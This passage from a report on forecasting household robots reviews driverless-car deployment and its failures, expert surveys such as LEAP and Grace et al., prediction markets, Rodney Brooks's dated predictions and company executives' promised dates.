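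The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that a top-of-the-range lidar had recently cost more than $75,000, and that Waymo had cut the cost by over 90%. A taxi can earn back the cost of expensive equipment over thousands of rides, which is one reason driverless cars arrived as taxis before families could buy them.

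When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can request help from a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a route. The car still does the steering and braking. Hubbard reports that cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 stops for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. Brooks had written in January that requests were believed to come every few miles. The two figures may measure different things, since a car can presumably get an answer without stopping.

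Brooks argues that this dependence on people falls short of level 4. Reimer says of Waymo, "It is not autonomous driving," and prefers to call it highly automated. The engineering standard that defines the levels is more permissive and distinguishes remote advice from driving. Forecasters have to decide whether remote advice is allowed before giving a date. Waymo has had a driverless service since 2020 if it is allowed, but otherwise no large American service has qualified.

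People also help the cars on the street. Brooks reports that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 through an app called Honk to do tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which the car cannot do itself.

### Failures of context

Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) argued that driving was much harder to automate than drone flight, because a car has to track everyone nearby and predict where they will go. It also argued that rules work badly when it is unclear which of them apply, and that a learning system might fail on events even slightly different from those it had encountered. Waymo's record with pedestrians has resolved much of the concern about tracking and predicting people, but the concern about unclear rules and unfamiliar events has held up better.

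The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car occurred in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and it restarted its prediction of her path each time. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee at the wheel was not watching the road.

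Cruise's worst failure happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the curb, as is sensible after most collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise was not fully open with regulators about what had happened, and General Motors suspended the service that year and disbanded it in December 2024.

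The Austin school district counted at least 19 times in late 2025 when a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus displaying its stop signals. Some of these violations happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. The company issued a recall in December, which for a driverless car usually means another software update.

That same month, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software correctly treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Stopped cars blocked intersections, and Waymo paused the service. A remote team that is large enough on a normal day can be much too small when every car has the same unusual problem.

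The longest-running problem is with closed freeway lanes. Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 cars after they drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). It had stopped freeway rides in May and began bringing them back in late July with corrections. On November 5 three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. Another tried to get past police cars that were holding back the traffic behind them. On November 11 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere.

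Two more recalls followed that month, one for closed lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem. The company said nobody had been hurt.

Brooks describes a milder case outside his own house, on a steep and narrow San Francisco street. A delivery truck was unloading a long pallet, and an empty Waymo coming down the hill tried three times to squeeze past. Brooks walked at the car to push it back, thinking it had not seen the driver behind the truck. A person would have realized the truck would be there for a while and turned round. This is one man's account, and he infers that a remote worker eventually sent the car back up the hill.

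The cars are good at seeing objects and predicting ordinary movement. Most of these failures happened when people had temporarily changed the rules of a place, with cones, a hand signal or a bus's stop sign, and the right action depended on knowing why. The crash figures show that a machine can be much safer than people on average without understanding such scenes as well as people do.

### From demonstration to service

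The delay between demonstration and service depends on which event starts the clock.

| Event | Date | Years since the 2007 race |
|---|---|---|
| Cars complete DARPA's course with traffic | November 2007 | 0 |
| A blind man rides alone in a Google car on public streets in Austin | October 2015 | 8 |
| Anyone can pay for a driverless ride in part of the Phoenix area | October 2020 | 13 |
| Waymo gives 10,000 rides a week | May 2023 | 15½ |
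| Waymo gives 250,000 rides a week | April 2025 | 17½ |
| Waymo gives 500,000 rides a week | Spring 2026 | 18½ |

The first paid driverless service open to the public began 13 years after driverless cars drove on a closed course and 5 years after the first solo ride on public streets. Six years later, the service is still absent from most American cities and accounts for a tiny share of driving where it exists.

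Waymo's growth has been fast but uneven. Its weekly rides doubled about every five months between May 2023 and April 2025, and eWeek calculated that at this rate they could reach a million by early 2026. The next doubling, to 500,000, took about a year, and in November Waymo still reported only more than half a million. Its miles in California nearly doubled over the past year. If that continued, its cars would do 1% of the state's driving in about 2031. If its miles grew by 50% a year, as its rides did, they would reach that share in about 2034. Both dates are more than two decades after the 2007 race, and 1% is a low threshold for wide use.

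### What carries over to other robots

Driving demands far more safety than most household work. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury about once in 5 million miles. Waymo's average ride in California is a little over 4 miles, so a human driver would have a serious crash about once in a million trips of that length. Most of a tidying robot's mistakes would only be a nuisance, although work with hot oil near a child would need something close to a car's reliability. The robot can also move slowly, and it can usually stop without endangering anyone. If safety caused most of the delay with cars, robots that do light chores could reach customers sooner.

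Household robots could also use the same shortcuts as driverless cars. A company could start with similar apartments, let the robot map each one, and have a remote worker answer its questions. A car that asks for help once every 200 miles does so roughly once every ten hours or more of driving at city speeds. A household robot that asked for help that rarely would need few people to support it.

In other respects, driving was easier to automate than housework. A car has to control its steering, power and brakes, and mainly has to avoid touching anything. A household robot has to touch things all day, including soft, slippery and breakable ones. Brooks says a humanoid robot has around 80 joints. Roads also have painted lanes, standard signs and laws that most road users know, whereas each family arranges its kitchen differently. More than a thousand cars can use the same map of San Francisco,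 but a map of a kitchen is useful to only one robot. Engineers can gather driving data by having people drive cars with sensors, while much of the data for robot arms comes from teleoperation, which is slow and costly.

The 13-year delay for driverless cars is hard to apply to household robots. Part of that time was spent waiting for better image recognition, which improved sharply after 2012 and which household robots have from the start. But cars could already steer and brake well enough in 2007, while robot hands in 2026 still handle many ordinary objects poorly. If the shrimp-cooking robot of January 2024 corresponds to the 2007 race, a 13-year delay would put the first paid, unsupervised robot cook in 2037. If it corresponds to the solo ride of 2015, the remaining five years would put that date in 2029. The 2007 race is the better match, because the robot had learned its dish from human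 demonstrations and nobody depended on it for meals.

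## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

A survey reports the median forecast of dozens or thousands of people rather than one person's. Surveys on the future of AI go back to at least 2009. Few ask about robots, and those mostly ask about single tasks, such as folding laundry or washing dishes. Some of the forecast dates have now passed. AI researchers were too optimistic about how soon robots would handle household objects, but they expected computers to take decades longer to do advanced mathematics than they did.

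### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first forecasts of the panel's 339 experts, who include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The monthly rounds, called waves, have covered subjects from robotics to cybercrime.

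Respondents in the first wave forecast what share of American ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide. The median expert expected 20% by the end of 2030, up from about 0.3% in late 2024. The median superforecaster expected less than half as much as the median expert, and the public expected about 12%. Dan Mayland works through the question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

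Waymo's weekly rides have roughly tripled since late 2024, so the share today is probably about 1%. Reaching 20% by the end of 2030 would take more than four doublings, or one about every eleven months. That is slightly faster than Waymo's last doubling, and sustaining it for four years seems optimistic. The experts' forecast also depends as much on fleet size, licences and prices as on ability, since Waymo could reach 20% with cars that are no better than today's at interpreting a closed freeway lane.

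The forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) are of little use for predicting when capable robots will arrive, because their definition of AGI excludes physical work. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This largely excludes the work of cooks, cleaners and nurses. In the April and May 2026 survey wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

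The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance only in the late 2050s, though medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. A forecaster could hold these views and still expect a robot that can clear an unfamiliar kitchen by 2035, or not until 2080.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the state of AI at the end of 2030, using three scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid progress. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes the slow scenario as one where AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and the rapid scenario as one where AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. A robot that good at physical tasks would presumably need most of the abilities that make up general context-awareness. The experts' average answer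 was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

The survey asked what share of the panel would say, after the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality, but the institute at first presented the 23% as the probability of rapid progress. The blogger titotal described the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose one forecaster is certain that most panelists will choose the moderate scenario and 23% will choose the rapid one. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose the rapid one. Both answer 23%, although the first sees no chance that a majority will choose rapid progress. The institute reworded its report after the criticism, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

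Critics also objected that the survey offered no scenario in which AI could not do fairly standard tasks that people did in homes and factories in 2025. Even the slow scenario had AI doing them, so someone who expected home robots to still work poorly in 2030 had to pick it. The institute replied that it had not designed this question to capture extreme possibilities and that its other questions, most of which have checkable answers, cover the full range better. That is a fair defense of the survey, but it means the 23% should carry very little weight as a forecast about robots.

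Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a perfectly worded question would therefore produce a wide spread of dates around the median.

### Laundry, LEGO and a race

The longest series of surveys began in 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results from the 352 who replied. Each person gave dates for only a few of 32 tasks, so the forecast for each task is based on a few dozen answers. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, build within a year a system that did the task.

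Three of the tasks needed a robot. The table also includes three occupations from the same survey and house wiring, which the researchers added to the 2023 edition. The dates are when the survey's forecasts reach a 50% chance.

| Task or occupation | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 2022 | 2033 or earlier | 2016 date missed |
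| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 | 2033 or earlier | 2016 date missed |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2028 | 2033 or earlier | Met in 2026 |
| Truck driver | 2027 | – | Not due; driverless trucks began commercial runs in Texas in 2025 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | – | Not due |
| Install the wiring in a new house | – | 2040 | Not due |
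| Surgeon | 2053 | – | Not due |

The fastest laundry robot of 2022, from a group led by the University of California, Berkeley, folded 30 to 40 garments an hour. That was several times the previous record but far slower than a shop assistant. Robots have since become better at folding, but the forecast date had already passed.

In 2024, no robot could open a box of LEGO and build whatever was in it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had two robot arms building simple brick structures in 2025, but the arms used a tool designed for gripping and twisting bricks, which the survey's wording rules out. One could defend the LEGO forecast on the grounds that the question was what a rich laboratory could do if it tried, and perhaps none tried hard. This defense is weaker for laundry, since companies and universities have worked on folding for years.

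The running forecast did better. At a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026, a humanoid robot built by the phone maker Honor covered about 21 kilometres in 50 minutes and 26 seconds without remote control, faster than the human world record. At that pace it would run 5 kilometres in about 12 minutes, faster than any person has run it on a road, so the milestone arrived about two years early.

To run on a marked course in its own lane, the robot needed strong legs, good balance and the ability to follow a route. It did not have to grasp anything or work out what anyone wanted. Of the three robot tasks, running depends least on hands, and it is the only one robots have done by the forecast date. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the record of the US roadmaps.

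### Later editions

A separate team surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, including some who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that these returning researchers moved their date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small enough that the change could be random. Researchers contacted for the first time gave dates similar to those from 2016. High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do all or nearly all tasks that people can. This formally includes housework, but respondents could answer without thinking about it.

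Grace's group repeated its survey in 2022, with 738 replies, and in 2023, with 2,778. Between these two editions, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the dates for individual tasks moved only about one year earlier on average. ChatGPT was released during that year, but it's hard to see what researchers could have learned from it or anything else that should shift the two kinds of forecast so differently. The dates for specific tasks probably deserve more trust, because respondents at least have something definite to imagine.

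By 2023 the researchers expected AI to have an even chance of doing all but six of 39 tasks within ten years. Of those six, only house wiring, at 17 years, needed a robot. The others were in mathematics and research, including proving theorems fit for a top journal, at 22 years, and solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, at 27 years. In 2025 the LEAP experts were somewhat bolder, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

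Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to be able to wire a house a decade before they could solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. But one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, about 24 years earlier than the survey's date, while electricians still wire houses. Moravec's paradox was more than thirty years old when the researchers answered, yet they apparently still judged difficulty partly by how hard people find a task.

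### Too late on software, too early on hands

Several reviews have found that forecasters generally underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that experts and superforecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert expected it in 2030, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

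The same thing happened with software in the spring of 2026. The research organization METR estimates the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert needs for them. LEAP's experts expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey round opened. By the time the round closed three weeks later, METR had measured Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

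The robot forecasts that have come due do not support moving every robot date earlier just because surveys were too pessimistic about mathematics. Company leaders did well in Todd's comparison, but car-company leaders were badly wrong about driverless cars, and researchers' forecasts for laundry and LEGO were too early. Software can practise on other software with little time or money, whereas a robot has to collect much of its experience at the speed of the physical world. Better AI could still make robots improve faster than they have so far.

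### How much housework robots could do

Researchers from the University of Oxford and Ochanomizu University in Tokyo asked 65 experts (29 British and 36 Japanese) about 17 kinds of unpaid domestic work, from cooking to looking after elderly relatives. For each task, the experts estimated what percentage of the time people now spend on it could be automated in five and in ten years. The average ten-year estimate was 39%. The experts answered in 2020 and 2021, so the ten-year forecast is for about 2030 or 2031.

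Grocery shopping had the highest figure, at 59%, and physical childcare the lowest, at 21%. A critic of LEAP, writing on the page of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, quotes 47% for washing dishes and finds the question confusing. Automating 47% of dishwashing could mean that a robot does the whole job in 47% of homes, or that a better dishwasher saves everyone 47% of the time while people still clear the table. Only the first requires a robot that understands a kitchen. Much of the time saved on shopping requires no robot in the home, because ordering online already replaces the trip.

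The order of the tasks is more useful than the percentages. The experts expected the least automation in physical childcare, which requires constant judgment about a person who moves unpredictably and cannot explain what is wrong. Some may also have considered what parents would accept, although the question was about what would be possible.

The British experts expected 42% of the time spent on domestic work to be automatable within ten years, and the Japanese experts 36%. British men were more optimistic than British women, as men usually are in surveys about technology, but Japanese men were more pessimistic than Japanese women. The researchers connect this difference to who does the housework. Working-age men do about half as much unpaid domestic work as women in Britain, and less than a fifth as much in Japan. It's plausible that people judge the difficulty of a chore partly from their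 experience of doing it, but with 65 people in four groups, a few unusual answers could also produce such a difference.

The ten-year date is about four years away. Rivière and Denain reviewed robots for Epoch AI and found that none were in commercial use for most household tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that in a test by the company Figure AI, robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes they had not seen before. This figure is not comparable with the 39%, because a robot that finishes half of its tasks in a test saves much less than half of a family's time. Someone still has to watch it and deal with the other half.

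### The RoboCup goal for 2050

RoboCup, an international robotics competition, held its first tournament in 1997. Its founders set a goal of having a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots beat the most recent World Cup winners, under the official rules of football, by the middle of the century. They supported the date by noting that it took about fifty years to get from the first digital computers to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. This is weak evidence, since they could equally have chosen a project that was still unfinished after fifty years.

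The goal is an unusually clear milestone because the opponents, rules and winning condition are fixed, and millions of people would be watching. It is also demanding, since each robot would have to follow 21 other players and a ball, predict what they will do next, run for ninety minutes and tackle people without injuring them.

But a football pitch is a highly prepared environment, with marked lines, a standard ball, written rules and players whose aims are known in advance. A team of robots could win the match even if none of them could tell rubbish from a half-eaten lunch, while a household robot with excellent judgment could be far too slow to play. Since 2006, RoboCup has also run a competition in which home robots do chores in a mock apartment, which is a closer test of general context-awareness.

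The 2050 date is a goal rather than an estimate, and the people best placed to judge it have often spent years working toward it. A survey about the date had only 39 participants, so even if they had been a random sample of the community, an even split among them could have meant that anywhere from a third to two-thirds of all members believed in the date.

### Who answers

About 22% of the researchers contacted replied in 2016, 17% in 2022 and about 15% in 2023. People with strong views about the future of AI may be more likely to fill in a long questionnaire on the subject. To check for this in the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues compared those who replied with a random sample of those they had contacted, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. They concluded that these characteristics could not have caused a large bias, but that something they had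 not measured might have.

Many respondents may never have worked with a robot, which is a more serious problem for the laundry and LEGO dates. Grace's surveys recruited people who had published in machine-learning and general AI conferences and journals, most of whom work on software. A specialist in image recognition, for example, might know little about why cloth is hard for a robot to fold.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) surveyed roboticists separately from AI researchers. The roboticists' median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2065, compared with 2061 for AI researchers and 2039 for non-experts. The four-year gap between the two expert groups is trivial for forecasts this distant, which is mildly reassuring about surveys that left out roboticists. However, the question covered machine intelligence as a whole,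 and a question about a physical task such as folding cloth might well have divided the two groups more. The much larger gap between experts and non-experts suggests that familiarity with the technology made people more cautious in 2017.

Answers also vary between groups of experts. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and would be able to do 40% in five years, 60% in ten and 90% in 25. Those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two more general conferences. People who expect human-level AI soon are presumably more likely to attend a conference about it. In the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and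 those from North America in 74. The median forecast can therefore shift by decades depending on who is surveyed.

### What the wording does

In 2023, Grace's group asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be the later one. Perhaps "occupation" made people think of surgeons and plumbers and the odd situations they deal with, while "task" made them think of something a computer does. If so, the researchers asked about occupations may have thought more about physical work, but neither group had to explain its answer in terms of such work.

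Forecast dates also depend on how the question is worded. Some respondents give the year by which they think an event has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. Others give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. The second method tends to produce later dates, although both are meant to measure the same beliefs. Grace and her colleagues used both and combined the results, which evens out the effect but doesn't show which method is more accurate.

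*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring as the main problems of expert surveys. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Asking the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does, helps separate real changes of mind from changes in who replied. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see the group's results and then answer again. This often brings their answers closer together, but the date they converge on can be wrong.

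Grace and colleagues defend their surveys on the grounds that researchers know the technology, that decisions about AI require some estimate of the future, and that a large survey at least shows what the field believes instead of what its most famous members say. They do not claim that their respondents are skilled forecasters. Their defense seems right, and it supports using the surveys as one piece of evidence, but a median of 2040 is still little more than a considered guess.

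Even with better sampling and wording, the tasks would be too narrow. The laundry question sets a good standard for speed and quality, the typical shop employee, but doesn't say where the laundry is or who is nearby. A robot could pass with a pile of shirts on a clean table and then fail in a bedroom where clean and dirty clothes lie on the same chair. A robot that did each of the 17 chores in the domestic survey separately would also never have to decide which to do first, and that was the most important decision in the kitchen with the hot pan.

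Wiring a house comes closer to requiring a person's understanding of their surroundings, because every building is a little different and a mistake can start a fire. The researchers gave it the latest date of any robot task on their 2023 list. But the task was to wire a new house, which is empty and comes with plans. To rewire an old house with a family living in it, a robot would have to find out what previous owners had done behind the walls, decide when it could safely cut the power, and keep children away from the open sockets. If the researchers had been asked about that, their median date would presumably have been later than 2040.

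## Dated predictions and forecasting questions

Some people have published dated predictions about robots under their own names, and forecasting websites collect estimates on questions with criteria set in advance. Both are easier to check than a survey median. Rodney Brooks has mostly been right about what robots would not do by now, although his wording makes that fairly easy. The heads of robot companies have missed most of their predicted dates that have already passed. Forecasters on public websites expect robots to do several difficult physical tasks by the early 2030s, but some of those dates are based on forecasts from fewer than 20 people.

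### The coffee test

According to Assembly Magazine, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee. This has become one of the best-known milestones for robots, and the usual version specifies an unfamiliar house. In Manifold's *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's*, the robot has to enter, find the kitchen, work out which tools and ingredients it needs, and make the coffee. People bet play money on Manifold, so the price of a bet serves as a probability.

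The test turns a vague ability into a task an observer can check, while keeping much of what makes the ability hard. The coffee is probably in a cupboard or an unlabelled jar, so the robot has to guess where people keep it and look there. An espresso machine, a French press and a jar of instant coffee each require different actions. The robot may also have to open a bag, scoop powder and pour boiling water.

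A robot that passed the test in many houses would show that it can search an unprepared place and use unfamiliar equipment. It would not show much judgment about people, because nobody has to be at home during the test. The robot never has to notice a guest asleep on the sofa before it starts the grinder, or a toddler within reach of the kettle. Passing would also be weak evidence that the robot could do other chores, because a company could train it in hundreds of kitchens only to make coffee.

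The wording doesn't specify the number of houses, the time limit or whether a remote operator may help. In January 2024 Figure AI showed a humanoid robot making coffee after ten hours of training, by putting a pod into a machine it had practised on and pressing the button. Manifold's *Will a human be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's* is a parody based on the fact that no human has been shown to pass the test either. Its traders put the chance of a human pass before 2040 at 76%. Nobody seems to have measured how often people succeed in a stranger's kitchen, and someone who only drinks instant coffee might well fail with an espresso machine.

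A stricter test could fix most of this. Suppose volunteers offer 29 houses that the company has never seen, and carry on with their morning while the robot works. The robot gets one instruction, half an hour and no remote help in each. If it succeeds in all 29, the testers can be 95% confident that it would succeed in at least 90% of similar houses. They could also wait until the robot is at the door to name the drink, so that a robot trained only to make coffee would fail if asked for tea.

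The existing bets have no such rules and few participants. In April 2025, 14 traders on Manifold gave an 80% chance of a pass before 2030. In November 2025, 18 traders gave a 56% chance of a pass before 2029. The extra year explains part of the difference, but with so few traders, a single bet can move the probability by many percentage points.

### Eleven medals in three months

Robots can also pass a milestone long before they have the ability it was supposed to represent. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 everyday tasks for humanoid robots, called the Humanoid Olympic Games. The tasks ranged from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that he expected the hardest to take a year to a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of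 the 15 in about three months.

Holson had believed that robots would need a sense of force to spread peanut butter and turn a key. The company's robots did both using only cameras, by watching how the knife and the bread bent. He had thought home robots were at least 15 years away, but he now says at least six, which means 2032 or later.

The way the robots had learned kept him from shortening his estimate further. People had teleoperated them through each task hundreds of times, and Holson thinks a different table, light or sock might make them fail. He estimates that each step towards handling more variety takes about ten times as much data. Rivière and Denain likewise warn against assuming that skills transfer unless a demonstration explicitly shows it. Holson's revision therefore seems about right. He learned that simple grippers can do much more than he had thought, which removes one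 obstacle to a home robot, but he learned very little about how robots cope with homes they have not seen.

A question's rules can also leave out the interesting part of a milestone. Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* allows a robot that engineers trained specifically for IKEA furniture, even if it never needs the instructions. A yes would therefore not necessarily show that a robot can read a leaflet and work out what to do. In October 2025, traders put the chance of a yes at 33%.

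### Brooks's dated predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, he explains that he was reacting to the hype of the time. He uses three labels:

- "NET 2030" (no earlier than) means that the event will not happen before 2030.
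- "BY 2030" means that it will have happened by then.
- "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means that it will not happen before 2050.

The table gives Brooks's main predictions about robots in and around homes, with the scores from his January 2026 scorecard and his summer 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's own score |
|---|---|---|
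| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 ("I hope!") | Open; very slow progress, except with suction grippers |
| A robot can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Lab demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration yet; product dates "in real danger" |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
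| A robot carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | Correct, second date called 18 months early |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot has any real idea of its own existence, or of people's as a six-year-old understands them | NIML | Open |

The prediction about getting around a home is modest. Brooks points out that children of three or four can do this in a house they have just entered, and a robot could do it without picking anything up. A product that met the prediction would have the perception and movement needed for general context-awareness, but it might still be unable to tell someone's lunch from rubbish.

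The last two predictions come closest to the judgment a household robot needs. A dog notices who has come in and often whether they are upset. A six-year-old can understand that a person who has gone to answer the door will want the rest of their meal. Brooks thinks both are much harder for a machine than most people imagine, but he gives no test for either. Some owners would probably say that a talking robot already "seems" as attentive as a dog. Language models can also answer many written questions about what people want and believe better than a six-year-old. Brooks presumably would not count that as a "real idea" of other people, but he has not said what would count, so he will have to judge the outcome himself.

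### Checking his scores

Brooks concluded in January 2026 that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic". But a "no earlier than" (NET) prediction can fail only if the event happens before the stated year. If no robot can wash an elderly person until 2090, "NET 2028" will still count as correct. In the table, only the prediction about hands also has a date by which something must happen. His record is therefore good evidence against people who expected such robots by the mid-2020s, but very little evidence of when they will arrive.

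Brooks seems to treat his NET ("no earlier than") dates as rough estimates. He says the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are in danger because nobody has demonstrated such a robot, but slow progress would make both predictions safer if they were read literally.

Brooks's scores for his household robot predictions are mostly right, but some of his comments are overstated. In January he wrote that nobody had demonstrated anything that could cover the last ten yards of a delivery. But in 2025 the Swiss company RIVR began a trial in Austin of a robot with wheels on its four legs that carries packages from a van to the doorstep. It leaves them outside, while Brooks's prediction was about delivery inside the front door. He also wrote that no home robot in a laboratory could navigate clutter and deal with even a single step. But Dreame and Eufy had shown machines for getting a vacuum cleaner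 up a staircase at a Berlin trade fair in September 2025, and Roborock showed a vacuum cleaner with legs in January 2026. Climbing a staircase at a trade fair is much easier than getting around almost any American home.

Two other marks are more doubtful. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks labels it "hemming and hawing", a fourth category he added later for things that appear to have happened but depend on people behind the scenes. The label is fair, since Waymo uses remote staff. However, he now agrees to count services with remote help when judging a separate prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. By the same rule, his 2032 prediction was wrong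 by about eight years.

Brooks's other doubtful score counts against him. He predicted that a conversational agent with long-term context would be in use by 2025, and scored this as too optimistic because language models had no lasting memory beyond the text they were given. But from April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations. Brooks wants something closer to a person's memory of events, but his original wording did not require that, so the prediction may have come true on time. In both cases he underestimates what machines can do, and neither case involves robot hands.

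Brooks also has a commercial interest. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik notes that Brooks is chief technology officer of Robust AI, which makes robots for warehouses and factories and so competes with humanoids for some of the same work. But Brooks also has experience few other forecasters have, since iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

### Hands until 2036

In March 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the following decade. His prediction about humanoids, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, is that "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He bases this largely on the importance of touch, which he thinks companies neglect. He also predicts that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be close to people unless someone develops new types of mechanical systems.

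In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration, and he treats deployment as a separate, later process. If skilled five-fingered hands still lack such a demonstration, ten years is a short time to get them into general use.

This prediction is harder to score than those from 2018, because "pathetic" has no threshold. Brooks allows that the hands in use may improve markedly over the decade and still be pathetic. If a robot on sale in 2034 can button a shirt in two minutes, he and Holson could watch the same video and disagree about whether the prediction came true. The part about safety is also hard to prove wrong, because it makes an exception for changed mechanics, and any company that makes a safe walking robot will probably have changed its mechanics somehow.

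Brooks's examples would make a better test. He says humanoid companies have not shown a robot picking up objects it cannot see, or holding several small objects in one hand and manipulating them at the same time. One could predict that no robot on sale before 2036 will do both at half the speed of a person. Brooks's prediction is also in some tension with his hope that dexterous hands will be generally available by 2040. Robot hands would have at most about four years to go from pathetic to widely sold, unless "dexterous" means something well short of human.

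### What company heads have promised

| Speaker and date | Claim | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla, August 2021 | A prototype humanoid "sometime next year" | 2022 | Met: one walked on stage in September 2022 |
| Musk, April 2022 | Production of a first version, he hoped, the next year | 2023 | Missed |
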